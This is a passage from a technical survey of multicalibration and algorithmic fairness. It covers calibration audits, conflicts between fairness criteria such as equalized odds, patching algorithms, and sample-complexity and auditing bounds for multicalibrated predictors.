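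They propose making the burden of proof explicit. An optimistic auditor accepts a model unless the data show that it falls below some standard for a group, while a pessimistic auditor rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard for every group. To apply this to calibration, suppose 50 members of a group receive the prediction 0.3 and 20 of them have the outcome. The method of Himmelreich and colleagues puts the true rate between about 0.29 and 0.51, so the optimist accepts the prediction. A pessimist who wants proof that the error is below 0.1 rejects it, and would even if exactly 15 people had the outcome, because the range would still run from 0.19 to 0.41. With so few people, the optimist will miss serious errors and the pessimist will reject every predictor. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) offers a Bayesian test for very small groups,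 but it tests for equal acceptance rates, not calibration.

### Calibration with coarse information

A lender can also use calibration to disguise deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are more common. The bank therefore bases its predictions on zip codes and ignores everything else, including income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, yet it can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including many who are creditworthy. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of their neighbourhood.

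Multicalibration prevents this scheme if the record includes income and credit history, because $C$ can then include the group of creditworthy residents in each zip code. This is its clearest advantage over calibration for a few large groups. But the bank may also control the record. If it deletes everything except the zip code, each zip code's average becomes the true probability given the remaining data, and a predictor that outputs this average is perfectly multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that their guarantee may mean little when the attributes are too limited to identify the qualified members of a community. An outside auditor with the credit histories could still expose the bank by checking calibration on groups that can't be identified from the bank's record.

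### Accuracy and equal error rates

The claim that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly is based on a theorem by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. For any set of predictors, some predictor is multicalibrated with error $\alpha$ and has an average squared distance from $p^*$ less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in the set. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the bound is 0.06, which is large given that the useless constant prediction for the two clinics had a squared loss only 0.01 higher than the informative one. The theorem therefore guarantees a small loss of accuracy only when $\alpha$ is very small. The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than the bound, because any large change that the procedure makes to the original predictions improves their accuracy.

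Other fairness criteria can conflict with accuracy much more directly. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires yes-or-no predictions to have the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the algorithm predicts it, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. A related criterion for probabilities, called balance, requires the average prediction for people who turn out to have the outcome to be the same in every group, and the average for people who don't to be the same in every group too.

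Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate their doubts about balance with weather forecasts. A year in advance, an algorithm forecasts ten winter days in two cities, giving a 0.8 probability of rain for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated in both. But the forecast for the dry days was 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's, and that the pessimistic forecasts hurt tourism. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones a year ahead. If hotels cancel outdoor events whenever the forecast is above ½, the false positive rate is 100 percent in A and zero in B, even though the forecasts lead to two mistakes in each city.

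No cleverer forecast would avoid this conflict unless it were perfect. Let $b$ be the base rate of a group, meaning the share of its members who have the outcome. Let $P$ be the average prediction for members who have the outcome and $N$ the average for those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the base rate:

$$bP + (1-b)N = b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1-b)N = b(1-P).$$

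Balance requires $P$ and $N$ to be the same in both groups. If $P$ is below 1, the ratio $b/(1-b)$ must equal $N/(1-P)$ in each group, so both groups must have the same base rate $b$. The only alternative is perfect prediction, with $P = 1$ and $N = 0$. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this theorem in 2016.

Chouldechova (2017) proved a counterpart for yes-or-no predictions, which Hedden also discusses. Write FPR and FNR for the two error rates and PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. Then

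$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Suppose an outcome occurs for 50 percent of one group and 25 percent of another. If, in both groups, 60 percent of positive predictions are correct and the algorithm misses 40 percent of people with the outcome, the false positive rate must be 40 percent in the first group and about 13 percent in the second. This explains how COMPAS could be about equally calibrated for Black and white defendants and still have the unequal error rates that ProPublica found.

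The conflict has one limited exception, which *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. Calibrated predictions can produce equal error rates once somebody turns them into decisions with a threshold. Here is an example with 400 people in each group:

| Group | Prediction | People | People with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 200 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
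| 2 | 0.5 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 250 | 25 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the false positive and false negative rates are both 25 percent in each group. At a threshold of 0.6, nobody in group 2 qualifies, and the two groups no longer have equal error rates. The equality at 0.4 depended on both the distribution of the predictions and the choice of threshold.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening to show how equalising false positive rates can lead to worse decisions. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affected 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans. If doctors screened everybody whose estimated risk was at least 1.5 percent, then among people without diabetes they would screen 79 percent of Asian Americans and 67 percent of white Americans. Equalising these false positive rates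 would require a different threshold for each group, so doctors would have to skip some higher-risk people or screen some lower-risk ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best policy for patients has unequal false positive rates.

Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, raises the same issue. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a genomics company that predicts its customers' risk. Lowering the predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would hide a real danger from them. But the company shouldn't rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to study both populations and predict accurately within each, even if that means a higher false positive rate for Ashkenazi customers.

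### The case for equal error rates

Defenders of equalized odds can accept all of this and still object that the rain example assumes away the problem. Unlike a weather forecast, a lender's prediction can harm the person it is about, because a creditworthy applicant loses a loan when the lender can't distinguish her from her neighbours. Multicalibration lets the lender treat that uncertainty as unavoidable. Equalized odds forces the lender to either accept less profitable decisions or find better information about the group with the higher error rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro made this argument about incentives in 2016.

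Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that false positive rates are a poor guide to the quality of information. They measured quality by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In a model of violent reoffending in Broward County, this figure was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the figure for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57.

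This shows that requiring equal false positive rates does not always reward better information. It is less conclusive against equalized odds, which also constrains false negatives. The worse scores raised the false negative rate by pushing reoffenders below the detention threshold, so a court that had to equalise both rates could not simply discard information in this way.

The best argument for equalized odds is that a group's base rate may result from injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that balance is inconsistent with $p^*$, but admit that someone could reply "yes, and purposely so!" If a community repays fewer loans because employers have underpaid its members for generations, a lender may have good reason to depart from accurate predictions in that community's favour. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that such corrective measures are important in many settings, and suggest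 applying the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro to a multicalibrated predictor. This combination separates the estimate of risk from the remedy, so people can see how large the correction is and argue about whether it is justified.

Hedden likewise suggests that the best response to an unjust outcome may be to change something other than the prediction, such as the decision threshold or the tax system. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for different lending standards when these would improve the long-run distribution of wealth, although they deny that equal error rates are a good way to choose them. A corrective measure makes little sense for Tay-Sachs, where the difference in base rates is genetic and a less accurate prediction would harm the people it was meant to favour.

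### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Hedden gives the best-known philosophical defence of calibration as a requirement of fairness. Hedden imagines that people receive coins at random, each labelled with its probability of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each coin's label, reports that number as the probability of heads, and predicts heads if it is above ½. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. In each room, the share of coins with a given label that land heads equals the label, so half of all the coins land heads. The false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent respectively.

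Hedden argues that the algorithm is perfectly fair, since it uses the only relevant information and ignores the rooms. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, calibration within groups, so the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness. Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary, since without it the same score would support different conclusions about members of different groups. But it is probably not sufficient, because fairness may also depend on how the algorithm works internally.

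Hedden acknowledges that the rooms differ from race and gender in an important way, since the rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence which coin a person has. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a reply whose authors accept that the other criteria are not necessary for every system, but deny that Hedden's argument applies to most automated decision systems in use. They think some of the criteria may still be necessary for some of the most common systems.

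Other critics doubt that fairness requires even calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend treating people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. Those estimates will usually be calibrated, but in their view calibration is largely incidental to the policy's appeal.

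*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats calibration as a matter of degree, measuring unfairness by the difference between two groups' outcome rates at the same score. This measure is zero if both groups have a rate of 0.4 at a score of 0.3, whereas the multicalibration error would be 0.1 in each group. Hedden suggests that fairness may require only that the groups' rates be equal, and that matching the score is a separate requirement for accuracy.

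All these authors are mainly concerned with a few socially important groups. Benjamin Eva, whose 2022 argument Hu discusses, thinks that requiring a criterion to hold for every group is too demanding. In Eva's example, an insurer assigns the same risk to young and old drivers with good credit, although the old ones are safer. It makes the opposite mistake among drivers with bad credit. Eva concludes that the insurer treats old drivers fairly as a group, because the errors offset each other, and would check only groups with social or historical significance. Hu objects that this does little for an old driver with good credit who pays too much. Multicalibration rules out this error if $C$ contains combinations of age and credit, but the fact that a group can be identified efficiently does not answer Eva's question of why it should matter morally.

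Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, rejects the terms of the debate, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we can assess its harms only by studying the organisation that uses it. The same multicalibrated risk score may lead one court to release more defendants and another to detain more, depending on the thresholds their judges apply.

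## How a multicalibrated predictor is learned, and how much data it takes

An algorithm can make any predictor multicalibrated by repeatedly finding a group for which the predictions are wrong and correcting them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved in 2017 that this procedure always finishes. Much of the later work tries to reach the same result with less data or computation.

### Patching one error at a time

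Call the members of a group $S$ who currently receive the prediction $v$ a slice. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any predictor, such as ½ for everybody.
2. Look for a slice whose average outcome differs from its prediction by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, ignoring very small slices.
3. Add the difference to the prediction of everybody in the slice, cutting the result off at 0 or 1.
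4. Go back to step 2, and stop when no such slice remains.

If the algorithm stops, its predictor is multicalibrated, because step 2 checks the definition directly. But it isn't obvious that the algorithm will stop. A patch moves people to a new predicted value, where they join others already there, and this can introduce errors in slices that were correct before.

The proof that it stops tracks the average squared distance from the true probabilities, $D(p) = \mathbb{E}[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2]$. Suppose a slice contains a share $m$ of the population (its mass) and its average outcome exceeds its prediction by $s$, where $s$ is negative if the prediction is too high. The average outcome in the slice equals the average of $p^*$, so adding $s$ to the predictions changes the distance by

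$$D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after}) = m\big(2s\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(x) - p(x) \mid \text{slice}] - s^2\big) = m(2s^2 - s^2) = ms^2.$$

Cutting a prediction off at 0 or 1 can only bring it closer to $p^*$, so every patch reduces $D$ by at least $ms^2$. The algorithm uses only the average outcome in the slice, not $p^*$ itself. If its estimate of $s$ is off by $e$, the reduction is $m(s^2 - e^2)$, so a patch still reduces $D$ as long as the error is smaller than the gap.

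$D$ cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of patches. The original definition requires each group to be at least a share $\gamma$ of the population and each slice to be at least a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of its group, so every patch has a mass of at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. With exact averages, each patch also shifts predictions by at least $\alpha$, so it lowers $D$ by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.05, each patch lowers $D$ by at least 0.000005. If everybody's prediction starts at ½, $D$ is at most 0.25, so there can be at most 50,000 patches. The actual number is usually much lower because most patches are larger than the minimum. The limit doesn't depend on how many groups $C$ contains.

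In the four-cell population, the outcome rate is 0.1 for people with neither or both traits and 0.5 for people with exactly one. The starting predictor predicts 0.3 for everyone, so $D$ is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Each patch below has a mass of ¼ and a shift of 0.2, so it reduces $D$ by $0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.01$.

| Patch | Slice | New prediction | $D$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither trait, prediction 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
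| 2 | Without A, prediction 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Without B, prediction 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Everybody, prediction 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the first patch uses a group defined by both traits. At the start, the errors within each single-trait group cancel, so checking those groups finds no error. After the first patch lowers the prediction for people with neither trait to 0.1, the only people without A who still receive 0.3 are those with B, so checking the group without A detects their error.

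A patch can also make some predictions worse. If the algorithm starts from ½ and checks the whole population first, it moves every prediction to 0.3. This halves $D$ from 0.08 to 0.04, but it worsens the predictions for the half of the population for whom ½ was exactly right. Later patches correct these predictions, but the guarantee of steady progress applies only to the average.

The finished predictor consists of the starting predictor and the list of patches. It scores a new person by going down the list in order and applying each shift whose slice contains that person. The predictor's complexity depends on the number of patches and how hard it is to test whether someone belongs to a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that a fairly simple multicalibrated predictor always exists, even if $C$ is enormous and $p^*$ is arbitrarily complicated.

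### Searching a large collection of groups

The number of patches is limited, but finding each one can take a long time. Checking every group takes time proportional to the size of $C$, which is feasible for the 77,520 combinations of four attributes out of 20, but not for all small circuits or all decision trees of moderate depth.

A faster search has to find an error without listing the groups, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weak agnostic learner. It receives examples $x$ with labels $z$ between −1 and 1. If some function $c$ in $C$ has a correlation $\mathbb{E}[c(x)z]$ above a threshold $\rho$, the learner must return a function $h$, also with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with $z$ is above a smaller threshold $\tau$. The learner is called agnostic because it doesn't assume that any function in $C$ fits the labels well. The function $h$ can come from outside $C$.

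To use the learner, take everybody who receives the prediction $v$ and label them with their error, $z = y - p(x)$. Everybody else gets the label 0. Suppose the members of $S$ in this level set have mass $m$ and an average error of $s$. Let $c(x)$ be 1 for members of $S$ and −1 for everybody else. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)z] = 2ms - \mathbb{E}[z].$$

The algorithm first calibrates the level set as a whole, which makes $\mathbb{E}[z]$ close to zero. A badly calibrated slice therefore produces a correlation of about $2ms$, and the learner returns some $h$ that is correlated with the errors. If $s$ is negative, the algorithm reverses the signs of the labels. Adding $\tau h(x)$ to the predictions in the level set reduces $D$ by at least $2\tau^2 - \tau^2 = \tau^2$, so the algorithm makes at most $1/\tau^2$ such updates. The function $h$ doesn't have to describe a group in $C$, since any update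 correlated with the errors brings the predictor closer to $p^*$.

Conversely, any algorithm that learns multicalibrated predictors can be used for weak agnostic learning. Multicalibration includes calibrated multiaccuracy, so thresholding the predictions at ½ gives a rule that does at least as well as every rule in $C$. When the predictor has error $\alpha$ and some rule in $C$ has correlation $\rho$, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtain a rule with correlation at least $\rho/4 - 4\alpha$, provided the minimum group size is small enough. The two tasks are equally hard, up to factors polynomial in the error and the group size.

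This equivalence suggests that learning a multicalibrated predictor can be computationally hard when the collection is very rich. Cryptographers believe there are pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips without it. Suppose $C$ contains the whole population and one group for each possible key, and a person has the outcome exactly when they belong to the group for one particular secret key. Everybody in that group has the outcome, so a perfectly multicalibrated predictor must give all of them a prediction of 1. Calibration over the whole population then forces it to give everybody else 0. The predictor would therefore get every outcome right, and an efficient algorithm that learned it without the key could tell the pseudorandom function from coin flips.

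Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that works for all collections $C$ must take time at least $|C|^t$ for some constant $t > 0$. This is a worst-case result. Ordinary regression and decision trees can often find large errors in real data, and boosting implementations of multicalibration depend on their doing so.

### Using the same data many times

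The algorithm has only a sample, so it must estimate the average outcome in each slice. If the slices were fixed in advance, standard statistics would show that the estimates are accurate for all of them at once, with a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of the number of slices. This is enough for multiaccuracy, where the algorithm checks the same groups in every round. But in multicalibration, the slices depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier estimates from the same data.

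Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the record, and the sample contains 101 yes-or-no traits for each of 400 people. By chance, the outcome rate in the sample will typically differ by about five percentage points between people with a given trait and people without it. A predictor that corrects for every trait adds up these chance differences. About two thirds of the people in the sample with predictions above ½ will have the outcome, so the predictor will seem to have found a real pattern if it is checked on the same sample. In a new sample, about half of the people with predictions above ½ would have the outcome.

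One safe solution is to collect new data for every patch, but this requires a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It limits how much replacing one person's record can change the probability of any output. An algorithm with this property cannot rely much on chance features of a particular sample. Other researchers had already shown that its answers also hold for the population, even when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

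In their version, the algorithm submits its current prediction for a slice instead of querying the slice's average outcome directly. A private mechanism then either confirms that the prediction is close enough or returns a noisy estimate of the true average. Confirmations reveal very little about the data, so the algorithm can receive a huge number of them. Only the estimates use much of the privacy allowance, and the argument about $D$ limits how many the algorithm can need.

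With $\lambda = \alpha$, the method requires a sample of order

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Collecting new data for each patch would require about $\log|C|/(\alpha^8\gamma^2)$ samples, even with a careful analysis. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, that is about 1,400 times as many as reusing the same data would require, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

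### Why accuracy survives

The argument about $D$ also shows why multicalibration reduces accuracy so little. If the algorithm starts from an existing predictor $h$, every correct patch brings the predictor closer to $p^*$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more general result that holds however the algorithm found the multicalibrated predictor.

Suppose $C$ includes the level sets of $h$. Let $p$ be perfectly multicalibrated on $C$. Among people with given values of both $h(x)$ and $p(x)$, the average of $p^*(x)$ must be $p(x)$, so the errors of $p$ average to zero. Expanding the square then gives

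$$\mathbb{E}[(h(x) - p^*(x))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h(x) - p(x))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2].$$

The new predictor is at least as accurate as $h$, and the improvement equals the average squared change in the predictions.

With imperfect multicalibration, the improvement may fall short of this by up to $4\alpha + \lambda$. Ignoring small level sets can reduce the improvement by up to another $\alpha$, so setting $\lambda = \alpha$ bounds the total loss in accuracy by $6\alpha$. The same argument works for any number of starting predictors at once if $C$ includes the level sets of each.

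The theorem applies to the whole population, so a patch that fits noise in the sample can still reduce accuracy. Ye and Li (*Multicalibration Boosting*, 2026) report a trade-off between calibration and predictive loss in simulations, and recommend stopping early to control it.

### From $\varepsilon^{-7}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$

The smallest sample size sufficient for multicalibration was unknown until April 2026, when *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) determined it for the averaged error, which weights each group's ECE by the group's share of the population. About $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are necessary and sufficient to keep this error below $\varepsilon$ for every group, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result applies when the number of groups may grow as some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

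Plain calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, since an algorithm can estimate the overall outcome rate and predict it for everybody. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 samples, compared with a million for multicalibration, ignoring constant factors.

Earlier methods needed far more samples. Collina and colleagues compared them by converting their guarantees to the same measure of error. A group with a share of less than $\varepsilon$ contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to the averaged error, so the original algorithm can use $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both of order $\varepsilon$, and it then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. Gupta and colleagues reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in 2022 with an algorithm that handles cases one at a time, and Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao obtained the same rate in 2023 by treating the problem as a game. A 2025 algorithm by Noarov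 and colleagues gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$ when converted to a fixed sample. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the three rates correspond to $10^{14}$, $10^8$ and $10^6$ samples.

The exponent 3 comes from balancing two kinds of error. Suppose a predictor uses $K$ evenly spaced values and the sample has $n$ people. Rounding each prediction to the nearest value causes an error of about $1/K$. If the values are equally common, about $n/K$ people receive each one, so the average outcome at each value has a random error of about $\sqrt{K/n}$. Using more values reduces the rounding error but increases the random error. The two balance at $K \approx n^{1/3}$, where both are about $n^{-1/3}$. An error of 0.01 therefore requires about 100 values with 10,000 people at each, or a million people in total.

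Plain calibration needs fewer samples because a predictor can give everybody the same value. Similarly, with $g$ groups, a predictor can give one value to each of the at most $2^g$ cells formed by sorting people according to which groups they belong to. Predicting the average outcome in each cell takes about $2^g\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, so for fixed $g$ the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ remains 2. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, three groups take about 80,000 samples, compared with a million for the general method, and the two bounds cross at about seven groups.

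### Why the third power is unavoidable

To prove that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are necessary, Collina and colleagues constructed groups that rule out such shortcuts. Their population contains $m$ equally common types of people, where $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor. The types are ordered so that the outcome rate never falls, and divided into consecutive pairs. In each pair, a hidden bit determines whether the second type has the same rate as the first or a rate about $1/(16m)$ higher. The next pair starts at a higher rate.

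If a predictor gives the same value $v$ to several neighbouring types, their errors can cancel. But the rates rise along the staircase, so the types with rates below $v$ all come before those with rates above it, and a group containing every type up to this dividing point would expose the errors. There are about $m$ such groups, one for each possible dividing point. Collina and colleagues built a collection of only about $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$ groups whose weighted combinations approximate all of them. They prove that, on this population, the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$ is at most $6(1 + \log_2 m)$ times the multicalibration error.

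A predictor with a small enough multicalibration error must therefore follow the staircase closely enough that we can read most of the hidden bits from its predictions. A few of the bits we read may be wrong, so the proof uses only patterns that differ from one another in at least an eighth of their bits, as in an error-correcting code. The correct pattern is then the allowed pattern closest to the bits we read.

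Recovering the pattern takes about $m^3$ samples, which is about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Distinguishing two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by about $1/m$ takes around $m^2$ tosses, so each type needs about $m^2$ observations, and each type makes up only $1/m$ of the sample.

The lower bound holds only if the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$ groups are enough. The exact trade-off between the number of groups and $\varepsilon$ remains open for numbers between a constant and $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$. The lower bound is for the worst case, and a real population may allow a simpler predictor. Collina and colleagues extend the result to some other summaries of a distribution, including certain quantiles.

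### Predicting one case at a time

A weather forecaster makes a prediction each day and then sees the outcome, rather than learning from a fixed sample, and the weather need not follow any stable pattern. Theorists model the worst case as an adversary who chooses the outcomes. They add up the calibration error over $T$ rounds, so a total of $T^{2/3}$ means an average error of $T^{-1/3}$ per round. At that rate, reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds.

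*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) proves that no forecaster can guarantee a total multicalibration error of lower order than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the best known algorithms. For plain calibration, researchers know only that the best rate is between $T^{0.54389}$ and slightly less than $T^{2/3}$.

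In the hardest cases, the forecaster already knows the true probability. In the simpler of the two constructions, each of the $T$ rounds comes with a number $x$ between ¼ and ¾, and the outcome occurs with probability $x$. There are about $T^{1/3}$ different values of $x$, so each appears about $T^{2/3}$ times. A forecaster who always predicts $x$ has a random error of about $\sqrt{T^{2/3}} = T^{1/3}$ at each value, or $T^{2/3}$ in total.

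In plain calibration, a forecaster can reduce this total by predicting something other than $x$, so that the errors this creates cancel the random ones. The construction prevents this by using three groups of rounds, according to whether the prediction is well above $x$, well below $x$, or close to $x$. Frequent deviations create a large error in one of the first two groups, and if deviations are rare, the random errors build up in the third.

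These groups depend on the forecaster's own predictions. If the groups depend only on $x$ and their number is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, so multicalibration is harder than plain calibration by at most a constant factor. But about $\log^3 T$ groups that depend only on $x$ are enough for the $T^{2/3}$ bound to apply again, apart from logarithmic factors.

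Multicalibration therefore needs about as many rounds against an adversary as samples from a stable population. The two numbers differ for plain calibration, where the lower bound of $T^{0.54389}$ against an adversary means that an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $\varepsilon^{-2.19}$ rounds, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples from a stable population. Neither multicalibration lower bound implies the other, because converting an online algorithm into a predictor for new cases adds an error of the same order, $T^{-1/3}$.

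### Whether the predictor must toss coins

That conversion also has a practical drawback. The algorithm processes the sample one person at a time and produces a slightly different prediction rule in each round. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random each time it makes a prediction, so two patients with identical records, or one patient scored twice, can receive different risk scores.

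Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, illustrate why it is hard to remove the randomness afterward. Suppose there are two equally common records, and the outcome never occurs for the first and always occurs for the second. The predictor chooses its output at random:

| Record | Outcome | Probability of predicting ⅓ | Probability of predicting ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
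| 1 | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 2 | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because one third of the people who receive ⅓ have the second record and hence the outcome, as do two thirds of those who receive ⅔. If we instead permanently fix one of the two values for each record, the predictor is no longer calibrated, whichever values we choose. The ECE is ⅙ if both records get the same value, ⅓ if the first gets ⅓ and the second gets ⅔, and ⅔ if those two values are swapped.

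Good deterministic predictors exist here, such as the one that predicts 0 for the first record and 1 for the second. The example shows only that fixing the coin tosses of a randomized predictor doesn't always give us one.

The difficulty comes from records that many people share. If every record is rare, we can toss the coins once during training and keep the results, because the random errors average out over many different records. If a record is very common, we can estimate its outcome rate directly from the sample. Neither method works for the records in between. With $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, fixing the coin tosses is safe for records with a share of up to about $\varepsilon^3$, while direct estimates are accurate enough only for records with a share of at least about $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which means a million samples, these limits are one in a million and one in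 a hundred. A record shared by one person in a thousand falls between them. It appears about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 0.03, but not 0.01.

Noarov and Roth close the gap by using whatever information is available about each record. The first part of the sample provides a confidence interval for each record's outcome rate, which is narrow for common records and runs from 0 to 1 for records missing from that part. A modified online algorithm then learns a randomized predictor from a second part, choosing only values in or near each record's interval. Finally, the method fixes the predictor's coin tosses by using a third part to divide the records missing from the first part into a finite number of cells, where all records in a cell share one toss.

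A rough calculation shows why this works. A record with share $q$ appears about $nq$ times in a sample of size $n$, so its interval is about $1/\sqrt{nq}$ wide. Fixing its coin toss adds variance of at most about $q^2 \times 1/(nq) = q/n$. The shares add up to 1, so the total variance is at most about $1/n$, whether the records are common or rare. The predictor uses about $1/\varepsilon$ values, and controlling the error at all of them together increases the typical error from $\sqrt{1/n}$ to about $\sqrt{1/(\varepsilon n)}$, which is $\varepsilon$ when $n = \varepsilon^{-3}$.

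A deterministic predictor published in June 2026 needs about $\varepsilon^{-3} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log|C|$ samples, which matches the best possible exponent. Noarov and Roth put the best earlier rate for deterministic predictors at about $\varepsilon^{-6}$, while Collina and colleagues list nothing better than $\varepsilon^{-7}$. The new predictor always gives identical records the same score, but the score for a rare record may still depend on a random choice made during training, so patients with similar records can receive different scores for no medical reason.

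### Learning without listing the groups

The algorithms that first achieved $\varepsilon^{-3}$ still list every group in $C$, or every member of a smaller collection that approximates it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that avoid this listing by using a subroutine for empirical risk minimization (ERM). The subroutine takes records with positive or negative weights and finds the function in $C$ that fits them best. Assuming access to such a subroutine sets aside the cryptographic obstacle, since no efficient version can exist for the hardest collections.

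The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the collection, which is the size of the largest set of records that the groups in $C$ can divide in every possible way. For a finite collection, $d$ is at most $\log_2|C|$. Okoroafor proved in October 2026 that about $d\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples and a polynomial number of calls to the subroutine are enough. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples or more. The final predictor can be deterministic if there is a computable way to order the records.

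A learner with unlimited computing power needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3} + d\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 10{,}000$, this is about $10^8$, compared with $10^{10}$ for a learner that uses the subroutine. Okoroafor shows that a learner that can access $C$ only through a polynomial number of calls cannot avoid the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ when $d$ is between about $1/\varepsilon$ and some power of $1/\varepsilon$. A learner that can examine how the groups are defined might do better.

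The same paper also covers auditing. Suppose a regulator wants to measure the multicalibration error of a predictor with $k$ different outputs. The regulator must add up each group's absolute errors at all $k$ values and find the group with the largest total. One call to the subroutine can find that group only if the regulator has already guessed the sign of the error at each value. There are $2^k$ possible combinations of signs, so an exact search would take $2^{100}$ calls for a predictor with 100 outputs.

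Okoroafor proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. For some collections, even estimating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, although the subroutine itself runs very fast on them. Fewer than $4k$ calls to the subroutine give a rough estimate, but it can be wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, which is 10 for a predictor with 100 outputs.

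The audit is easier under a stricter standard, swap multicalibration, which, like strict multicalibration, allows a different worst group at each predicted value. The regulator can then search for the worst group at each value separately, with two calls to the subroutine per value, or 200 in total. But learning a swap multicalibrated predictor requires about $d\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power. With ordinary multicalibration, a company may be able to train a predictor efficiently even though a regulator with the same subroutine has no efficient way to measure the error of an arbitrary predictor.

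## Outcome indistinguishability and the meaning of an individual's probability

A doctor tells a patient that she has a 30 percent chance of surviving for five years. She will either survive or not, and nobody can repeat those five years to count how often she does. Calibration and multicalibration avoid this difficulty by checking averages over many people, but they do not settle what the probability means for one person.

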